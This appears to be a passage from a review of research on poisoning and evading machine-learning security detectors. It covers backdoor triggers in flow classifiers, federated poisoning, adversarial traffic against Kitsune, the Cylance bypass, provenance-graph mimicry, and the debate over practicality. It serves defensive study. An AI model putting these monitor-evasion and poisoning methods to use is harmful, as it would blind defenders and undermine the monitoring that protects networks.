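Means and variances give extreme values a lot of influence. Take a hundred measurements of 10 and add five of 1,000. The mean rises from 10 to 57, but the median, which is the middle value when the measurements are in order, stays at 10. The effect on measures of spread is larger still. The standard deviation goes from 0 to about 211, so Denning's test with d = 4 would now accept anything up to about 900. A robust alternative is the median absolute deviation:

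MAD = median of |xᵢ − median(x)|

In this example it stays at 0.

Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by an estimator's breakdown point, the share of the data that an attacker must control to move the estimate as far as they like. An attacker can do this to a mean with a single value, however large the dataset, but needs to control half of the data to do it to a median.

Rubinstein and colleagues built a replacement detector, ANTIDOTE, on this principle. It looks for the directions with the greatest median absolute deviation instead of the greatest variance, and centres the data on a multidimensional version of the median. It also sets its alarm threshold from medians, using a distribution that allows for more extreme values than the normal curve does. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) had already reported in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on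 PCA* that a simpler fix, giving PCA more directions, did not protect it.

Rubinstein and colleagues reported that poisoning had little effect on the robust model, and that without poisoning its misses and false alarms did not differ significantly from those of ordinary PCA. In one example with 35% poisoning by the all-knowing attacker, PCA's main direction shifted sharply towards the attacked route, while ANTIDOTE's moved noticeably less. These attacks exploit variance, however, and an attacker who knew that the defender had switched to medians might poison the data differently.

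Smaller amounts of poison can still do harm even when the breakdown point is high. Real measurements vary, so adding five high false values to a hundred honest ones moves the median from the middle of the honest values to the 53rd lowest. One such shift hardly matters, but a detector that trains on whatever it accepted last week might accumulate many.

### How far a limited attacker can move a detector

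Experiments like these show that particular attacks work, but not how much the best possible attack could achieve. *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) answered that question for a very simple detector, which flags any new point further than a distance r from the centre of its training data. Accepted points join the training data and move the centre. An attacker who knows the algorithm and the data can send points that are just within r of the centre, all in the direction of the planned attack, until the centre is close enough for the attack itself to be accepted.

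Let D be how far the centre has moved towards the attack, measured in multiples of r, after i attack points. The detector starts with n training points. If it never forgets anything, the best possible attack achieves

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

so the number of points an attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance. If the detector keeps only n points' worth of data, giving up old data as new data arrives, the best attack achieves D = i/n under two natural ways of forgetting. With n = 1,000, moving the centre by three radii takes at least 19,000 attack points in the first case and 3,000 in the second. Forgetting lets a detector follow changes in the network, and it is also what makes the detector easy to move. Kloft and Laskov tried a third rule, which replaces the old point nearest to the new one in order to preserve variety. In simulations it still gave way at a steady rate, only more slowly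 when the data had few dimensions.

So far the attacker has supplied all of the new data. In practice other people use the network too, and their traffic pulls the centre back. Suppose that a share ν of the new points comes from the attacker. Each attack point moves the centre forward by 1/n, and each normal point moves it back by D/n on average. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν) × D, so the expected displacement never exceeds

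D = ν ÷ (1 − ν)

however long the attacker continues. An attack that needs a displacement of D therefore fails on average unless the attacker controls at least D ÷ (1 + D) of the traffic. Below that share, patience doesn't help.

Kloft and Laskov checked the formula with 2,950 normal requests to a German research institute's web server and 20 types of attack from Metasploit, a standard toolkit for security testing. For one exploit, the formula gave a critical share of 15.2%. In simulation, the attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. Across all 20 types, the critical share ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%.

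These shares are low because the exploits started close to the boundary, between 0.06 and 0.18 radii outside it. For an attack one full radius outside, the attacker would have to supply half of the traffic. Features that separate attacks more clearly from normal requests therefore help defend against poisoning as well as catch more attacks. The attacker also needs to send more requests on a busier site. To supply 5.5% of the requests, an attacker needs about 580 a day on a server that gets 10,000 honest ones, and 5.8 million on a server that gets 100 million.

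The bound assumes that normal traffic stays centred where it began. If the network is drifting, normal traffic no longer pulls the centre back, and drift in a convenient direction could help an attacker. The proof covers only the simplest way of forgetting old data in the simplest kind of anomaly detector. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a dissertation from Purdue University, estimates the smallest number of poisoned samples an attacker should expect to need against three more complex methods, and compares the estimates with tests on standard datasets.

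Percentages from different studies are hard to compare because they are shares of different things. In Perdisci and colleagues' experiments, half of the suspicious pool was five flows. Nine per cent of the traffic on a backbone link can be a very large volume, and few attackers could generate that much without someone noticing the cost.

### Hidden triggers in flow classifiers

A backdoor can work without shifting the whole model. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) studied backdoors in supervised classifiers that sort network flows by the application that produced them or into malicious and harmless ones. In this attack, known as clean-label poisoning, the attacker can tamper with training data but cannot change the labels or any other part of the training process. These limits fit network defence, where an outsider may be able to influence the traffic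 in a training set but has no access to the system that labels it.

The attacker needs a pattern that the classifier will learn to associate with the wrong class from only a few examples. Severi and colleagues chose such patterns, called triggers, using interpretability techniques, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a model's decisions. They found triggers that worked "even at very low poisoning rates". They also tried to make the triggers hard to notice, in one case with a statistical model that generates plausible combinations of feature values.

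Robust statistics offer much less protection here. A median ignores a few extreme values, but training samples with a good clean-label trigger have correct labels and avoid extreme values. During the real attack, however, the attacker faces the same obstacle as in evasion, having to send real traffic whose computed features contain the trigger.

### Detectors that many sites train together

A single site encounters only a few attacks, so security companies and their customers benefit from pooling what they learn, but sharing raw telemetry would expose private information. In federated learning, each participant trains a model on its own data and sends only the model, or changes to it, to a server that combines them. The central operator cannot inspect the training data, and a single corrupt participant can influence the detector that everyone uses.

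*Poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment*, from the Finnish security company F-Secure, describes an attack on a detector that records which programs start which other programs and treats rare pairs as suspicious. One participant adds many rare program launches unrelated to the planned intrusion. These fill the bottom of the shared distribution and lower the thresholds below which a launch counts as anomalous. The launch that the attacker cares about then looks less unusual, even though nobody has added a record of it.

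In another attack, the participant reports negative values for a pair of programs. The server can easily stop this by rejecting any model that contains them, since a computer can't start a program a negative number of times. The attack shows that a federated participant can send any numbers the server will accept, whereas someone poisoning a network detector must send traffic that can really exist.

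F-Secure describes one group of defences meant to detect and discard poisoned models. Detection is hard when honest participants differ. A hospital's computers run different programs from a bank's, so its model may look strange without being malicious. The server could also take a median across participants, which limits the influence of any one of them. But that would discount an attack that only one honest site had seen, and learning about such attacks is a large part of the reason for pooling. A related project report by F-Secure (2020) covers mitigation for a wider class of anomaly detectors that compare events with a threshold.

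### Fast retraining against careful vetting

A detector that keeps all its old data is harder to poison but slower to adapt than one that discards data quickly. Frequent retraining may also hinder evasion, because it replaces the model that the attacker has studied. Huang and colleagues considered secure retraining an open problem in 2011, and there is still no general solution.

*NLLog* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how delay might increase false alarms. NLLog turns log entries into short sentences, converts these into numbers, and classifies whole sessions as normal or anomalous. On a public set of 2.65 million intrusion alerts, it falsely flagged 0.14% of normal test sessions when the training and test sets were split without regard to time, and 0.90% when it was trained on the oldest 80% of sessions and tested on the newest 20%. Ageing is probably not the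 only cause of the increase, since the newest data also contained a much higher proportion of attacks.

NLLog shows another way an attacker could poison a detector. It gives more weight to sentences with rare words, on the theory that unusual messages matter more for security, and it calculates rarity from the training logs. If an attacker could make a word that signals an attack common in those logs, the word would lose weight. Ndichu and colleagues assume that attackers can generate log entries through normal use of the system and choose some of the values in them, but cannot alter the logging software or the model. NLLog fixes its weights after training, so new log entries can't change them until the next training run. The researchers tested both deliberate poisoning of the weights and contamination that builds up over repeated retraining, and they don't claim that the system is fully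 robust to either.

Defenders can vet data by waiting before they use it. The Polygraph paper suggested taking harmless traffic from a recording old enough that no attacker could have known about the flaw a new worm would exploit. Newsome and colleagues later found that a patient attacker can get around this by planting an arbitrary pattern in the traffic before having any flaw to exploit, then building the worm around that pattern months later. Waiting still gives defenders time to discover a break-in and remove the traffic connected with it, but it makes the detector less current.

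Another option is to test what each new example does to the model. In a method called Reject On Negative Impact, the defender trains one model with the example and one without it, compares their accuracy on cases with known answers, and discards the example if it lowers accuracy substantially. Huang and colleagues report that this rejected every message in one type of attack on a spam filter, where the attacker sends emails full of ordinary words so that the filter learns to block legitimate mail. When there was no attack, the test raised the filter's accuracy on spam from 80% to 87% but lowered its accuracy on legitimate mail from 98% to 95%.

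Applying this method to a detector that processes millions of events a day would take a lot of computation, since every candidate requires another round of training. The method also depends on trustworthy labels, which anomaly detectors usually lack. Because it tests examples one at a time, it can miss a slow attack in which each example does almost no harm. It can also miss a backdoor, which may not reduce accuracy on the test cases at all.

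Provenance records, which show where each piece of training data came from, let a defender remove everything from a source that later turns out to be malicious and limit how much any source contributes. For the simple detector that Kloft and Laskov analysed, a limit below the critical share would defeat the attack, provided that each source is a separate party. On the open internet, though, one attacker may send traffic from thousands of addresses. Inside a company, a defender can link activity to known machines and staff accounts, but an intruder who steals an account also gains its good reputation. The saved notes and response procedures that security agents consult need provenance records too, because an attacker may have influenced them.

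## Adversarial examples applied to network traffic and host records, 2014 to 2023

The evasion attacks of the early 2000s mostly required someone to study one detector closely and design a disguise for it. From about 2014, work on image recognition offered a more general method. Researchers had found that changing an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice could make a classifier give a wrong answer. They called these altered inputs adversarial examples, and a standard optimisation algorithm could find them for many models. Security researchers then tried the same approach on detectors.

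### The optimisation problem

In the formulation of Pierazzi and colleagues, reduced to two classes, an attacker in feature space looks for the change δ that solves

minimise s(x + δ), with δ in Ω

where s is the detector's "attack" score minus its "harmless" score and Ω is the set of changes the attacker can make. Any score below zero evades the detector, but a cautious attacker may aim for s(x + δ) < −κ, which leaves a margin κ in case the real detector differs from the one the attacker had in mind.

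The gradient of the score s contains one number for each feature, the rate at which s rises as that feature increases and the others stay the same. The attacker lowers the score by moving every feature a small step against the gradient, then recalculates the gradient at the new point and repeats.

In the simplest detectors, the score is a weighted sum of the features, and the gradient is the list of weights. Suppose there are 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.05 or −0.05. Changing one feature by 0.02 moves the score by only 0.001, but changing all of them by 0.02 in the right directions moves it by 1. Many tiny changes can therefore add up to reverse the detector's verdict.

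### Attacking a model from outside

Calculating the gradient requires access to the model's internals. An attacker without that access can develop an attack on a substitute model, and it often transfers to the target because models trained for the same task on similar data tend to learn the same patterns. If a neural network and a decision tree have both learned that floods consist of very short connections, longer connections will probably help a flood evade both. Transfer can fail when the two models use different features or have different decision boundaries, and an attacker who never sees the target's verdicts will not know that it has failed.

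An attacker who can submit inputs and see the detector's scores can estimate the gradient without a substitute model, by changing one feature at a time and recording how the score changes. With 1,000 features, this takes about 1,000 queries per step, though better methods need far fewer. If the detector returns only "attack" or "harmless", the attacker can use those answers as labels to train a substitute, or make random changes and build on the ones that help.

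This kind of access is more realistic when the detector runs on the customer's own devices. Mukherjee, Wiedemeier and colleagues (2023) note in *Evading Provenance-Based ML Detectors with Adversarial System Actions* that many commercial security products install a trained model there. A determined attacker can get a copy of the model and test against it in private, which is rarely possible with a network sensor.

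### Why traffic is harder to alter than an image

Network features depend on one another, so an attacker cannot set each one independently to any permitted value, as is possible with the pixels of an image. Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, give this difficulty as a reason why studies of machine-learning network detectors often overlook adversarial examples.

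The size of a change also matters differently for network traffic than for images. Keeping pixel changes small ensures that a person still sees the same picture. Nobody looks at a feature vector, and the receiving server responds only to the traffic, so a tiny change to one feature might break the attack while a huge change to another might not affect it.

Pierazzi and colleagues therefore apply their four constraints to the real object instead of just limiting δ. The available transformations may work in only one direction, since an attacker can often safely add code to a program but not remove any. Preserved semantics, which means that the altered object still does its job, is hard to verify because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically. Pierazzi and colleagues define it by a set of tests that both versions must pass. Checking plausibility may take human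 judgement. Robustness to preprocessing rules out some easy disguises, such as unused code that the defender removes before classifying the program.

They also proved two results about when an attack on the real object exists. It can exist only if some change in feature space succeeds within the limits on the features. Such a change does not guarantee a real attack unless the attacker also knows how to change any feature by any permitted amount, as with pixels. A defender can therefore learn more from a feature-space search that correctly finds no attack than from one that finds many, because the absence of attacks even under the looser feature limits rules out attacks on real objects.

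Their own experiment showed that the constraints do not rule out attacks. They used about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malicious, and two classifiers that judge an app without running it. The attacker knew everything about both classifiers and could add code taken from harmless apps. Every malicious app that the tool managed to process evaded detection, usually after a few minutes. The second classifier spread its weights more evenly to force an attacker to change more features, but the attack still succeeded with larger changes. The researchers modified real apps and confirmed that the altered versions still installed and started. This was a fairly light test of whether the apps still worked, but the added code was designed never to run, so it should not have interfered.

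### IDSGAN and feature values without traffic

*IDSGAN* (Lin, Shi and Xue, 2018), one of the first attempts to use the new methods against network detectors, worked entirely in feature space. It used NSL-KDD, a revised version of a public 1999 dataset that describes each connection by 41 features. The attacker could see a detector's classifications but not its design.

The system is a generative adversarial network, which trains two neural networks against each other. The generator takes an attack record, adds random numbers and outputs an altered record. The detector labels the altered records along with normal ones, and the second network, the discriminator, learns to reproduce those labels. The attacker controls the discriminator and can therefore use its gradients to improve the generator.

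Lin and colleagues tested seven types of detector, which caught between 73% and 85% of denial-of-service records before the attack and at most 1.6% after it. The results for two rarer types of intrusion are less informative because the detectors caught at most 13% of those even before the attack.

Lin and colleagues kept fixed the features they considered essential to each type of attack and let the generator alter the rest. When they fixed another 12 features for denial of service, detectors caught between 0.6% and 71% of the altered records. The detector that caught 71% had caught 77% before the generator altered the records. The method's success therefore depended heavily on the assumption about which features an attacker can change.

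That assumption looks too generous. For denial of service, the generator could not change the features describing connections in the past two seconds, but could change those describing the past 100 connections. In a flood of more than 50 connections a second, the last 100 all fall within the last two seconds, so the two groups describe much the same traffic and an attacker could hardly alter one without altering the other. Lin and colleagues acknowledged not working with raw traffic. Their training also required the detector's verdicts throughout 100 passes over the data, far more feedback than an outsider could expect from a network IDS.

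### Changing real packets

Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, describe an attacker who must change packets rather than feature values and receives no verdicts or scores from the detector. The attack therefore relies on transfer from a substitute model, which the attacker trains to distinguish malicious traffic from harmless traffic collected on a network they control.

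The attack first uses a generative network to find feature vectors that the substitute model classifies as harmless but that are close to those of the original malicious traffic. A search algorithm then tries many variations of that traffic and keeps the one whose features are closest to these vectors. The attacker only calculates features from traffic, so there is no need to reverse the feature extraction. The variations can delay packets and insert extra ones that the victim should ignore, but they never delete or reorder the original packets. In the main tests, the attacker could send up to 50% more packets and take up to five times as long.

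The main target was Kitsune, an anomaly detector built from neural networks that learn to reproduce the features of normal traffic. It flags traffic whose features the networks reproduce badly. The researchers took six kinds of attack from two public collections of recorded traffic. The table gives the share of previously detected malicious traffic that escaped Kitsune after the changes.

| Attack | Attacker knows all of Kitsune's features | Attacker knows none of them |
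|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 99% | 83% |
| Fuzzing (sending malformed input to find flaws) | 99% | 83% |
| Port scan | 98% | 36% |
| Denial of service through a device-discovery protocol | 79% | 53% |
| Password guessing | 72% | 50% |
| Distributed denial of service | 56% | 33% |

Han and colleagues called it frightening that an attacker with no knowledge of the detector could do so well. The figures support some concern, but knowing the features made a large difference, especially for port scans. Even if a third or more of the traffic escapes detection, the attack may not stay hidden, because the rest can still set off alerts.

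Kitsune's model had the highest evasion rate, although it also had one of the best detection rates on ordinary botnet traffic. An isolation forest, which flags points that are easy to separate from the rest, missed between 18% and 37% of the altered botnet and distributed denial-of-service traffic. Detectors that used features of whole flows were slightly harder to evade than those that used features of individual packets.

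The new attack also beat an earlier one that assumed full access to the detector. Since an attacker with full access can do anything a less informed attacker can, the earlier attack must have been far from the best possible. The same may be true of the new one, so these numbers are not an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve.

To check that the attacks still worked, Han and colleagues replayed the original and altered traffic in a test network. The altered botnet scan, for example, found the same eight open devices as the original. But slowing the traffic weakened the denial-of-service floods, which depend on volume. The researchers prepared all the changes in advance from recordings, so the experiment doesn't show an attacker adjusting a live intrusion.

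Han and colleagues also proposed a defence called adversarial feature reduction. The defender runs the attack against their own detector, measures how close each feature came to the attacker's target, and deletes the features that were easiest to move. Removing a fifth of the features cut the evasion rate by more than 50% in most cases and changed the detector's ordinary performance by no more than about 5%. Adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data, helped much less, and less consistently. Han and colleagues explained that retraining on altered feature vectors does not stop an attacker from moving the weak features. Their own defence has a similar limitation, because it removes the features that one particular attack exploits, and an attacker with other ways of changing traffic might find weaknesses among those that remain.

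### The bypass of a commercial malware classifier

In July 2019, the Australian company Skylight Cyber published an attack on CylancePROTECT, a commercial product that uses a neural network to classify program files as malicious or harmless. The company's researchers studied how the product extracts features and found that it relied heavily on text inside the file. They could then make the product accept a real malicious file by adding certain text to it, without rewriting the program.

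Skylight reported that the method worked on all of the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384, according to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. Cylance's own tests found a 50% success rate, according to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, an American group that publicises software flaws. An attacker would not need many attempts at either rate.

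BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed the problem and promised an automatic update within days. It then disputed Skylight's description of the attack as a "universal bypass", saying that the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. To fix the problem, the company added checks for feature tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Removing those features resembles the defence that Han and colleagues later tested on network traffic.

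The CERT Coordination Center expected the update to stop the published attack and make similar ones harder to find, but thought that the remaining features almost certainly still gave attackers enough to tamper with. It based this on neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, and acknowledged that public evidence was lacking on whether the structure of program files restricts attackers more than in those fields. It advised developers to keep signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

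### Mimicry in provenance graphs

By this time, many researchers working on host detection had moved from sequences of system calls to provenance graphs. These graphs show how programs, files and network connections affected one another, so a detector can connect a suspicious file to the browser that downloaded it hours earlier. This context seemed to make attacks harder to disguise than in 2002, when Wagner and Soto padded an attack with harmless system calls.

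In *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (2023), Goyal, Han and colleagues showed that much of this context is lost before the detector decides. A graph can have millions of links, so the detector breaks it into small neighbourhoods or short paths and summarises those in a fixed-length list of numbers. One detector they studied covers no more than three steps from any point, and another limits paths to a length of ten. If an intruder starts activity beyond that distance from the original break-in, the detector can't distinguish it from anyone else's.

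The intruder can then dilute the evidence. In one dataset, the recordings of an attack had about 28,000 links on average. Adding 300,000 links copied from normal behaviour reduces the attack to about 9% of the graph, and a detector that averages over the whole graph barely registers it. If a detector examines only the rarest paths, the intruder instead adds even rarer paths that the detector has learned to accept, and these push the attack out of the sample.

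Goyal and colleagues tested five detectors, three of which they had to rebuild or adapt because no usable original was available. All of the attacks evaded the detector they were aimed at, but the data contained only two different attacks, one of which the dataset's creators had recorded 100 times. For that repeated attack, evading one detector took up to 300,000 extra links, about as many as a normal recording contains, while evading another took only 9,000.

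Most of these experiments altered recorded graphs. The intruder could read the system's logs, or infer roughly what they contained, and could only add activity. The researchers assumed log integrity held throughout, but it offered no protection because every added record accurately described something the intruder had done.

They also ran a live test on virtual machines, using a real browser exploit and then visiting harmless websites as cover. When the intruder knew which sites the user normally visited, the attack evaded all three detectors. An intruder who had to guess also raised no alarm, but some of the cover activity appeared among the 20 most unusual paths that one detector selected.

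The disguises transferred poorly between these detectors, and only one of the three worked on a second detector as well as its original target. Goyal and colleagues found a combination of two disguises that evaded three detectors at once, but the same two applied in the opposite order failed. Changing a detector's settings without telling the attacker made almost no difference to the attacks' success rate, which never fell below 86%.

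A general-purpose method fared worse than these hand-designed disguises. The researchers gave an existing program, which learns by trial and error how to alter graphs, seven days to evade the simplest detector. It never succeeded, while their own method took under two seconds. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the program's developers had tested it only on changes to a single link. Still, it suggests that understanding how a detector discards information can help an attacker more than a powerful search.

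Mukherjee and colleagues took an approach closer to the one used on images, but translated the changes into real system actions. Their attacker uses public records of normal program behavior to find attack steps that would look rare, such as a text editor opening a network connection. The attacker replaces these with more common sequences that achieve the same thing, and queries the detector only to learn when to stop. The researchers trained four detectors on activity from an average of 86 machines over 13 months, then tested them with two staged intrusions and 5,925 samples of malware that avoids leaving files on disk. The altered attacks reduced detection rates by up to 59%. This result is weaker than Goyal and colleagues' complete evasion, but it covers a broader set of attacks and an attacker who could not read the victim's logs.

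Goyal and colleagues suggested that detectors might resist dilution if they judged individual programs, files or links instead of the whole graph, because harmless activity elsewhere would then do little to hide a malicious program. Newer detectors do this, and Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban note that earlier evasion methods largely do not address them. These detectors also consider the order and meaning of events, so an attacker gains less by making an attack's steps common. *MirGuard* (2025) presents another provenance detector, designed to withstand manipulation of the graph.

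## The dispute over whether evasion is practical, 2021 to 2026

Many experiments with adversarial examples gave the attacker information that an outsider seldom has, such as the detector's gradients or thousands of its classifications. Since about 2021, some researchers have therefore argued that evasion of learned network detectors is mostly a laboratory problem, and that defenders who prepare for it may neglect more likely threats. Others reply that an intruder can evade detection without this information. Which side is right affects how defenders should spend their money, since most proposed defences need extra computation or specialist staff, and some also make the detector less accurate.

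### What an intruder can know and change

In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021), Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues examined five kinds of power an attacker might have over a detector and asked how likely an attacker is to have each. They assumed an intruder who already controls at least one machine inside the monitored network and wants to stay hidden.

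| Power | How realistic | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the training data | Rarely | The organisation restricts access to it, or an outside vendor holds it |
| Knowledge of the trained model | Very rarely | Few machines can even contact the detector, and a vendor's code may be unreadable |
| Knowledge of the features | In part | Network detectors measure similar things, so an expert can guess many of them |
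| Feedback from the detector | Occasionally, and not much | Alerts go to the defender's staff, and every probe risks discovery |
| Direct control of feature values | Almost never | The attacker would have to take over part of the detector, but can alter real traffic instead |

An intruder who had taken over the detector would not need subtle evasion. Feedback is the most debatable of the five. Automatic blocking provides some feedback, but the attacker has to know that the blocking depends on the detector. An attacker who finds out which commercial product the target uses can also buy a copy and test against it privately, though the target's settings may differ. Detectors that run on users' own machines are much easier to study. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack on the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser. Researchers worked out the filter's main features by testing pages,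 then disguised a malicious page so that its score fell from 0.99 to 0.45.

They thought the most realistic attacker alters real traffic with partial knowledge of the features and no feedback. They believed people of average skill could do this with few resources, so they were criticizing unrealistic research more than reassuring defenders. One attack they considered realistic, by Aiken and Scott-Hayward, needed only some knowledge of the features and cut the detection rate from 99.9% to 70%. Another, by Wu and colleagues, used a few dozen verdicts from the detector and evaded botnet detectors in almost 80% of cases.

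Few researchers had tested attackers like these. Of the roughly 40 attacks in Apruzzese and colleagues' survey, which ran to March 2021, only five altered real traffic. Apruzzese and colleagues also argued that an intruder cannot usefully influence a detector's retraining without seeing the training set. That seems too confident, because the chaff attack on backbone detectors did not require the attacker to see it.

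### What real attackers do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence from outside the laboratory. They found no cases involving adversarial examples or gradients in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. A security company also gave them data from a phishing-website detector it operated. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others and found tricks that phishers had used for decades.

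In a 2021 contest, teams tried to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the team that came third used 608 and submitted first. Both relied entirely on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort by counting queries, which here would leave out the time the winners spent thinking. Of 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with adversarial machine learning. Three of those 88 gave a cost in money, and none accounted for people's time.

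The sceptics' best argument is that an attacker will choose the easiest method that works, and a learned model is usually only one part of the defence. Facebook's spam detection, another of Apruzzese and colleagues' cases, has several layers. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to probe the system with many queries, and the system does not return its result immediately. An attack has to pass every layer, and a gradient helps with only some of them. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues likewise point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study a model in isolation when in practice it belongs to a larger pipeline.

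The evidence about real attackers leaves out evasions that nobody noticed. The phishing data also included only pages that the detector was uncertain about, so it would not contain a page that an attacker had moved well past the decision boundary. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged these limits in a conference talk on the paper, where their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)".

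The phishing pages also support the other side, because old and simple tricks still confused a modern commercial detector. Gradients make a search more efficient, but an attacker can search without them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes and keeps the best one, and assumes the rest of the strategy would be much the same as with gradients. The cost argument depends on the price of skilled labour, so it would weaken if software could do more of that work.

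### The attack tree

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) go further than either of these in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, first posted in 2023 and revised in March 2026. They present the attacker's problem as an attack tree, a diagram that breaks a goal down into the steps needed to achieve it. The goal at the top is to fool the detector, and the two alternatives below it are to alter the feature values or to alter the packets.

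To alter feature values directly, an attacker needs access to them inside the detector, which an outsider lacks, and must also know which ones can change and have up-to-date knowledge of the model. Changing packets is easier to start, since attackers can always modify their own. They must then keep the traffic valid, keep the attack working, account for other features that change as a side effect, and know enough about the features and the model to choose useful changes. The attacker needs all of these together, so moderate doubts about each add up. If five independent steps each had a 50% chance of success, all five would succeed only about 3% of the time.

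elShehaby and Matrawy found three routes through the tree that looked feasible, and a difficulty with each:

- **Blind changes.** Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024) added small amounts of random padding to packets, with no knowledge of the detector. This can backfire by making the traffic easier to detect, and the attacker has no way to tell.
- **Indirect signals.** Ennaji and colleagues (2025) inferred a detector's behaviour from response times and processor use. These signals also vary with the load on the network, and collecting them takes a long time, during which someone may discover the intruder.
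- **A substitute model.** Debicha and colleagues (2023) trained a substitute on traffic captured from infected machines and then changed only the duration, packet count and byte count of botnet traffic. They assumed that the attacker had half of the target's training data, which is far more than an intruder could expect to collect.

elShehaby and Matrawy overstate some of the obstacles to evasion. They write that existing attacks on real traffic lack any check that the altered traffic still does harm, but Han and colleagues had made such a check in 2021. They also treat features of the server's replies as out of the attacker's reach. This is reasonable when an outsider attacks a company's web server, but an infected machine inside the company often communicates with a server that the attacker also controls, so the attacker can shape the traffic in both directions.

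The two sides are closer than the paper's title suggests. elShehaby and Matrawy write that the three remaining routes could "potentially be lethal", but they object that none of them works reliably. How much that unreliability matters depends on the attacker. A spy with one chance to enter a particular ministry may not want to rely on a change that could make detection more likely. A criminal group that attacks thousands of companies can accept many failures and will probably keep using whatever works often enough.

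### Retraining as a defence

elShehaby and Matrawy argue that evasion is hardest against a detector that retrains, because the model an attacker studied may be gone by the time the attack is ready. They tested this on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset of simulated attacks and ordinary traffic from 2018, with three kinds of detector. The attacker knew everything about one day's model and could change feature values directly. The researchers then ran the same altered records against models retrained one and two days later, each on a random sample of all the data so far.

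The table gives the detectors' accuracy under projected gradient descent, one of three attacks tested. This attack starts at a random point and follows the gradient step by step, keeping the total change to the input within a fixed limit.

| Detector | No attack | Attack on the model it was made for | After one retraining | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
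| Convolutional network | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Support vector machine (a linear classifier) | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Retraining clearly helped, even though the researchers added no adversarial examples to the training data. But accuracy overstates the recovery. The ordinary neural network detected all of the attacks at first, but only half after the researchers altered them. It detected 90% after one retraining and 86% after two, so one attack in seven still got through two days later. Because the researchers also altered the harmless test records, the accuracy figures combine missed attacks with false alarms on altered traffic. Most of the convolutional network's errors on the altered records were false alarms, which an attacker trying to hide would not want to cause.

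Surprisingly, the linear classifier's accuracy returned exactly to the original figure after one day, although the new model had learned partly from the same data as the old one. In other experiments, attacks have transferred between quite different models, so one would expect some to survive a single retraining. These attacks may have failed because they stayed close to the original records and only just crossed the decision boundary, where a small shift could undo them. An attacker who expected retraining could aim further past the boundary, but the experiment did not test that.

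It covered only three days and an attacker who never updated the attack. elShehaby and Matrawy also expect retraining to have little effect on blind changes, which don't depend on the model and which they consider the most practical. By the sceptics' own account, retraining therefore protects most against the least likely attackers. It also takes computing time and gives an intruder a chance to poison the new model.

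### Old datasets and misleading scores

All of these numbers depend on test data that may not resemble a real network. About a third of the attacks in the 2021 survey used the KDD99 dataset, whose traffic was by then more than 20 years old. The 2026 experiments described here rely mainly on newer datasets, but these date from 2015 and 2018. Liu and colleagues (2022) found errors in how features were calculated and traffic was labelled in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and released a corrected version. The retraining experiment used the original, which elShehaby and Matrawy cleaned themselves.

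A more basic problem is that a detector can score well by learning a quirk of the dataset. Arp and colleagues listed this and other pitfalls in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), including information leaking from the test data into training and test conditions unlike those the detector will run in. Atif and Ali designed the experiments in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (September 2026) to avoid these mistakes, and found a clear example of one while doing so.

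They compared XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, with RoBERTa, a small language model that they trained to classify flows written out as text. They used data from an Australian network in 2015 and a Canadian network in 2018, with the same features calculated for both. One feature was "time to live", a counter that the sending computer sets and each router along the way reduces by one. Its value depends on the sender's operating system and distance, not on what the sender is doing. In the Australian dataset, different machines had produced the harmless and the malicious traffic, so a detector could separate the two by recognising the machines.

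Atif and Ali measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alerts that are real) and recall (the share of attacks detected):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

They removed suspicious features in stages, trained XGBoost on the Australian network each time, and tested it on both.

| Features removed | F1, same network | F1, other network |
|---|---|---|
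| Time to live | 0.997 | 0.049 |
| Also packet lengths | 0.997 | 0.028 |
| Also three features of the connection's settings | 0.997 | 0.812 |

The usual test (first column of scores) does not distinguish a detector that works on another network from two that miss more than 96% of the attacks there. A study of evasion against either of those two would be testing how to fool a detector that had mostly learned to recognise particular machines.

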